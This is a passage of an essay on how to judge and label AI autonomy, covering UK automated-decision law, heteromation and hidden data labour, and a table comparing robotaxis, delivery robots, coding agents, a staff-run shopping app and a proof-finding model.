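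The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. The Act gives companies more freedom than EU law does to let software make significant decisions, but they must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

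Neither legal system sets a minimum review time or rejection rate. Rejection rates and tests with planted mistakes can show whether someone is really checking a coding agent's actions, and they would be useful evidence here too.

A company that tells investors its AI decides alone may have an incentive to tell a data protection authority that its staff decide. An auditor can learn a lot by comparing the two statements.

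The legal test is deliberately narrow. It doesn't cover a robotaxi's choice of lane. It also excludes the work of the people who labelled the training data, so a court could find a decision solely automated even though the software depended on thousands of data workers.

### The case for calling AI a hybrid

Researchers who object to calling AI autonomous are mainly concerned with those data workers. Many of them use the concept of heteromation, which Ekbia and Nardi introduced in 2014. According to a summary of their paper in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, older automation was meant to keep people out of the system at nearly every point, whereas heteromated systems push critical tasks onto their users, who become indispensable.

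*On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) applies the idea to robots. Its best example is PARO, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, whose inventor describes it as acting autonomously. Researchers who watched PARO in an American nursing home found that residents often ignored it or hesitated to touch it, and that most of the successful sessions began when staff or relatives encouraged them. PARO moves and responds to touch by itself, but people do part of the therapy. Counting only the commands operators send to the robot would miss this work.

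Owners of robot vacuum cleaners do unrecognised work too. They pick things up off the floor, block off places where the robot gets stuck and free it when it does. If this takes 10 minutes and vacuuming by hand would take 20, the human time share is 50%, even though the robot does all the vacuuming.

Nemer and Sobral extend the argument to AI in general. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, they write that hidden labour "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". They mean that AI systems get their data, meaning and usefulness from workers. They also argue that stories about automation help hide this labour and the global inequality that makes it cheap.

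*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, by Rani and Williams of the International Labour Organization, explains why it matters to workers whether a system is called autonomous. They report that 55–56% of the data workers surveyed in India, and up to half of those in Kenya, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Yet these workers spent their days on repetitive labelling and checking, and some content moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds. Customers who believe that software does all this work have no reason to ask about the conditions. Rani and Williams want AI companies to disclose where their training data came from and submit to independent audits of working conditions, similar to fair-trade labelling in agriculture.

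Guest takes the strongest position, arguing that no machine can be fully independent of people because even turning a computer off and on again is ultimately a person's decision.

However, not all of these critics want to call AI a partner. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) objects that the language of collaboration gives AI credit that belongs to the people behind it, and prefers to call AI a tool or an instrument. Ekbia and colleagues warn against treating work with robots as a simple partnership, because someone owns the robot and profits from the work. "Hybrid" could mislead in the same way if readers imagine a person and a machine working as equals.

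### Objections to the label, and the replies

Critics can point out that the hybrid label covers too much. A 2017 post on the anthropology blog CASTAC, by the researchers who coined "heteromation", applies the term to supermarket self-checkouts, volunteer work for science projects, creative activity in computer games and online customer reviews. If a system is a hybrid whenever it depends on people somewhere, the label also applies to every tool and to anyone who was taught by other people.

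The early version of the concept answers this objection because it did draw a distinction. In 2015, Ekbia and colleagues contrasted heteromation with automation in areas such as manufacturing and data processing, where machines largely run on their own. But Ekbia and Nardi, in *From Form to Content*, later described heteromation as a method of accumulating capital that relies on masses of free or cheap human labour. That definition concerns who profits from the work, so it can apply to a system in which people do very little of the work at runtime.

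Guest accepts that all systems involve people, then sorts them further. In Guest's scheme, an alarm clock is a neutral replacement with no human in the loop apart from its user, whereas a chatbot is a harmful displacement that hides a great deal of labour. But Guest gives language models, image generators and chatbots the same ratings for harm, loss of skill and hidden labour, so a buyer couldn't use those ratings to distinguish a chatbot that answers by itself from one with hidden workers typing its answers.

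Defenders could also reply that a statement true of every product can still be worth making. If most people believed that food appeared in shops without farmers, telling them otherwise would be useful. That is a good reason to teach the public about data work, but Rani and Williams's own comparison with fair trade supports more specific labels, since a fair-trade mark is useful because some coffee doesn't have it.

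Another objection is that helping a machine a little is very different from doing its job. The label "hybrid" would cover both Waymo, whose cars drive themselves with some human advice, and Nate, an app whose staff allegedly typed in the orders.

Brief help may still be decisive. A nurse who spends a minute introducing PARO to a resident may determine whether the whole session works. But that is no reason to use the same word for both companies, because one could say what would happen without the help.

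A system's dependence on people also changes over time, so a label can become outdated. Presto's newest version, for example, needed its remote workers less often than earlier versions did. An article that correctly called Presto a human service could be wrong a few years later.

Companies keep finding new tasks for people as they automate the old ones, which Gray and Suri call the paradox of automation's last mile. An industry can therefore depend on people indefinitely even if each of its products depends on them less over time. A claim about how much a product depends on people should give the product's version and the date, and a claim about the whole industry needs evidence from many products.

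Critics of AI autonomy could accept all three objections and keep most of their argument if they said whether the human work they meant was done by hidden workers, by the user or by the people who produced the training data.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the criteria to five systems. SAE International's levels formally cover only road vehicles, so the second column applies the question behind them to the other systems. The numbers in the third column are levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

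| System | Who does the work, and who responds to failure? | Who decides and acts? | What is the user's role? | Who chooses the goal? | Fair description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with remote advice | Software does both, if it can always stop safely | Software, close to 10 | Observer | Passenger | Drives itself in a set area, with remote advice |
| Delivery robot that people drive at hard spots | Software on easy stretches, a person at hard spots | Close to 10 on easy stretches, 1 at hard spots | Observer | Customer | Drives itself for a stated share of the distance |
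| Coding agent that needs approvals | The agent works, and the user responds when it stops | The agent, with permission: 5 | Approver | User | Does the work, but acts only with permission |
| Shopping app run by hidden staff | Staff do both | Staff: 1, though it looks like 7 | Observer | Shopper | A shopping service run by people |
| Model that found a proof from one prompt | The model works, and a proof checker or a person catches mistakes | The model, which then reports: 7 | Observer | Whoever posed the problem | Found the proof by itself, but did not choose the problem |

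The first three criteria favour calling the robotaxi autonomous, while a researcher who studies heteromation would point to the remote staff and call it a hybrid. Passengers ride without a driver, though the company still needs its remote agents to keep every trip going. "Drives itself, with remote advice" covers both facts. Adding how often the advice comes would be more informative, but robotaxi companies have so far refused to disclose this.

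The delivery robot is harder to classify because its level depends on what happens just before a person takes control. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down, parks itself at the roadside and waits for a remote driver to bring it back. It remains Level 4 because it reached safety by itself. By analogy, a robot that stops on the pavement before a difficult crossing and waits for an operator could also count as Level 4. One that needs the operator to take over in the middle of the road would be closer to Level 3. People could drive both kinds of robot for the same 0.8% of the distance, so Baemin's figure doesn't show which kind it has. The user's role doesn't distinguish them either, because the customer is an observer in both cases.

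The coding agent is halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at 5 out of 10, but near the top of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's, at 4 out of 5. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 10 are all for machines that act without asking, and differ mostly in how much the machine tells people afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang have only one level for agents that need no approval. A company that advertises a "level 4" or "level 5" agent therefore has to name the scale. The level stays the same on both scales even if the user approves everything without reading it. In a decision about someone's loan, the law might treat that approval as a token gesture.

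Judging the shopping app only by the user's role would be misleading, because a shopper who taps once and waits has the same role as the observer of a fully autonomous agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang wrote their scale for developers, who know what is inside their own systems, so it wasn't meant for finding hidden workers. If the allegations against Nate are true, even "hybrid" is too generous for the period when staff entered nearly every order, because it suggests that the AI did a substantial part of the job.

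The disagreement about the proof is over where the job begins. Aletheia's developers would rate such a result as essentially autonomous if the prompt only stated the problem and people added nothing essential afterwards. King would want to know whether the system could also choose its questions and revise its ideas. A mathematician who already has a problem can leave the rest of the work to the model, but a university that wanted to replace a research group with it would still need someone to decide which problems are worth solving.
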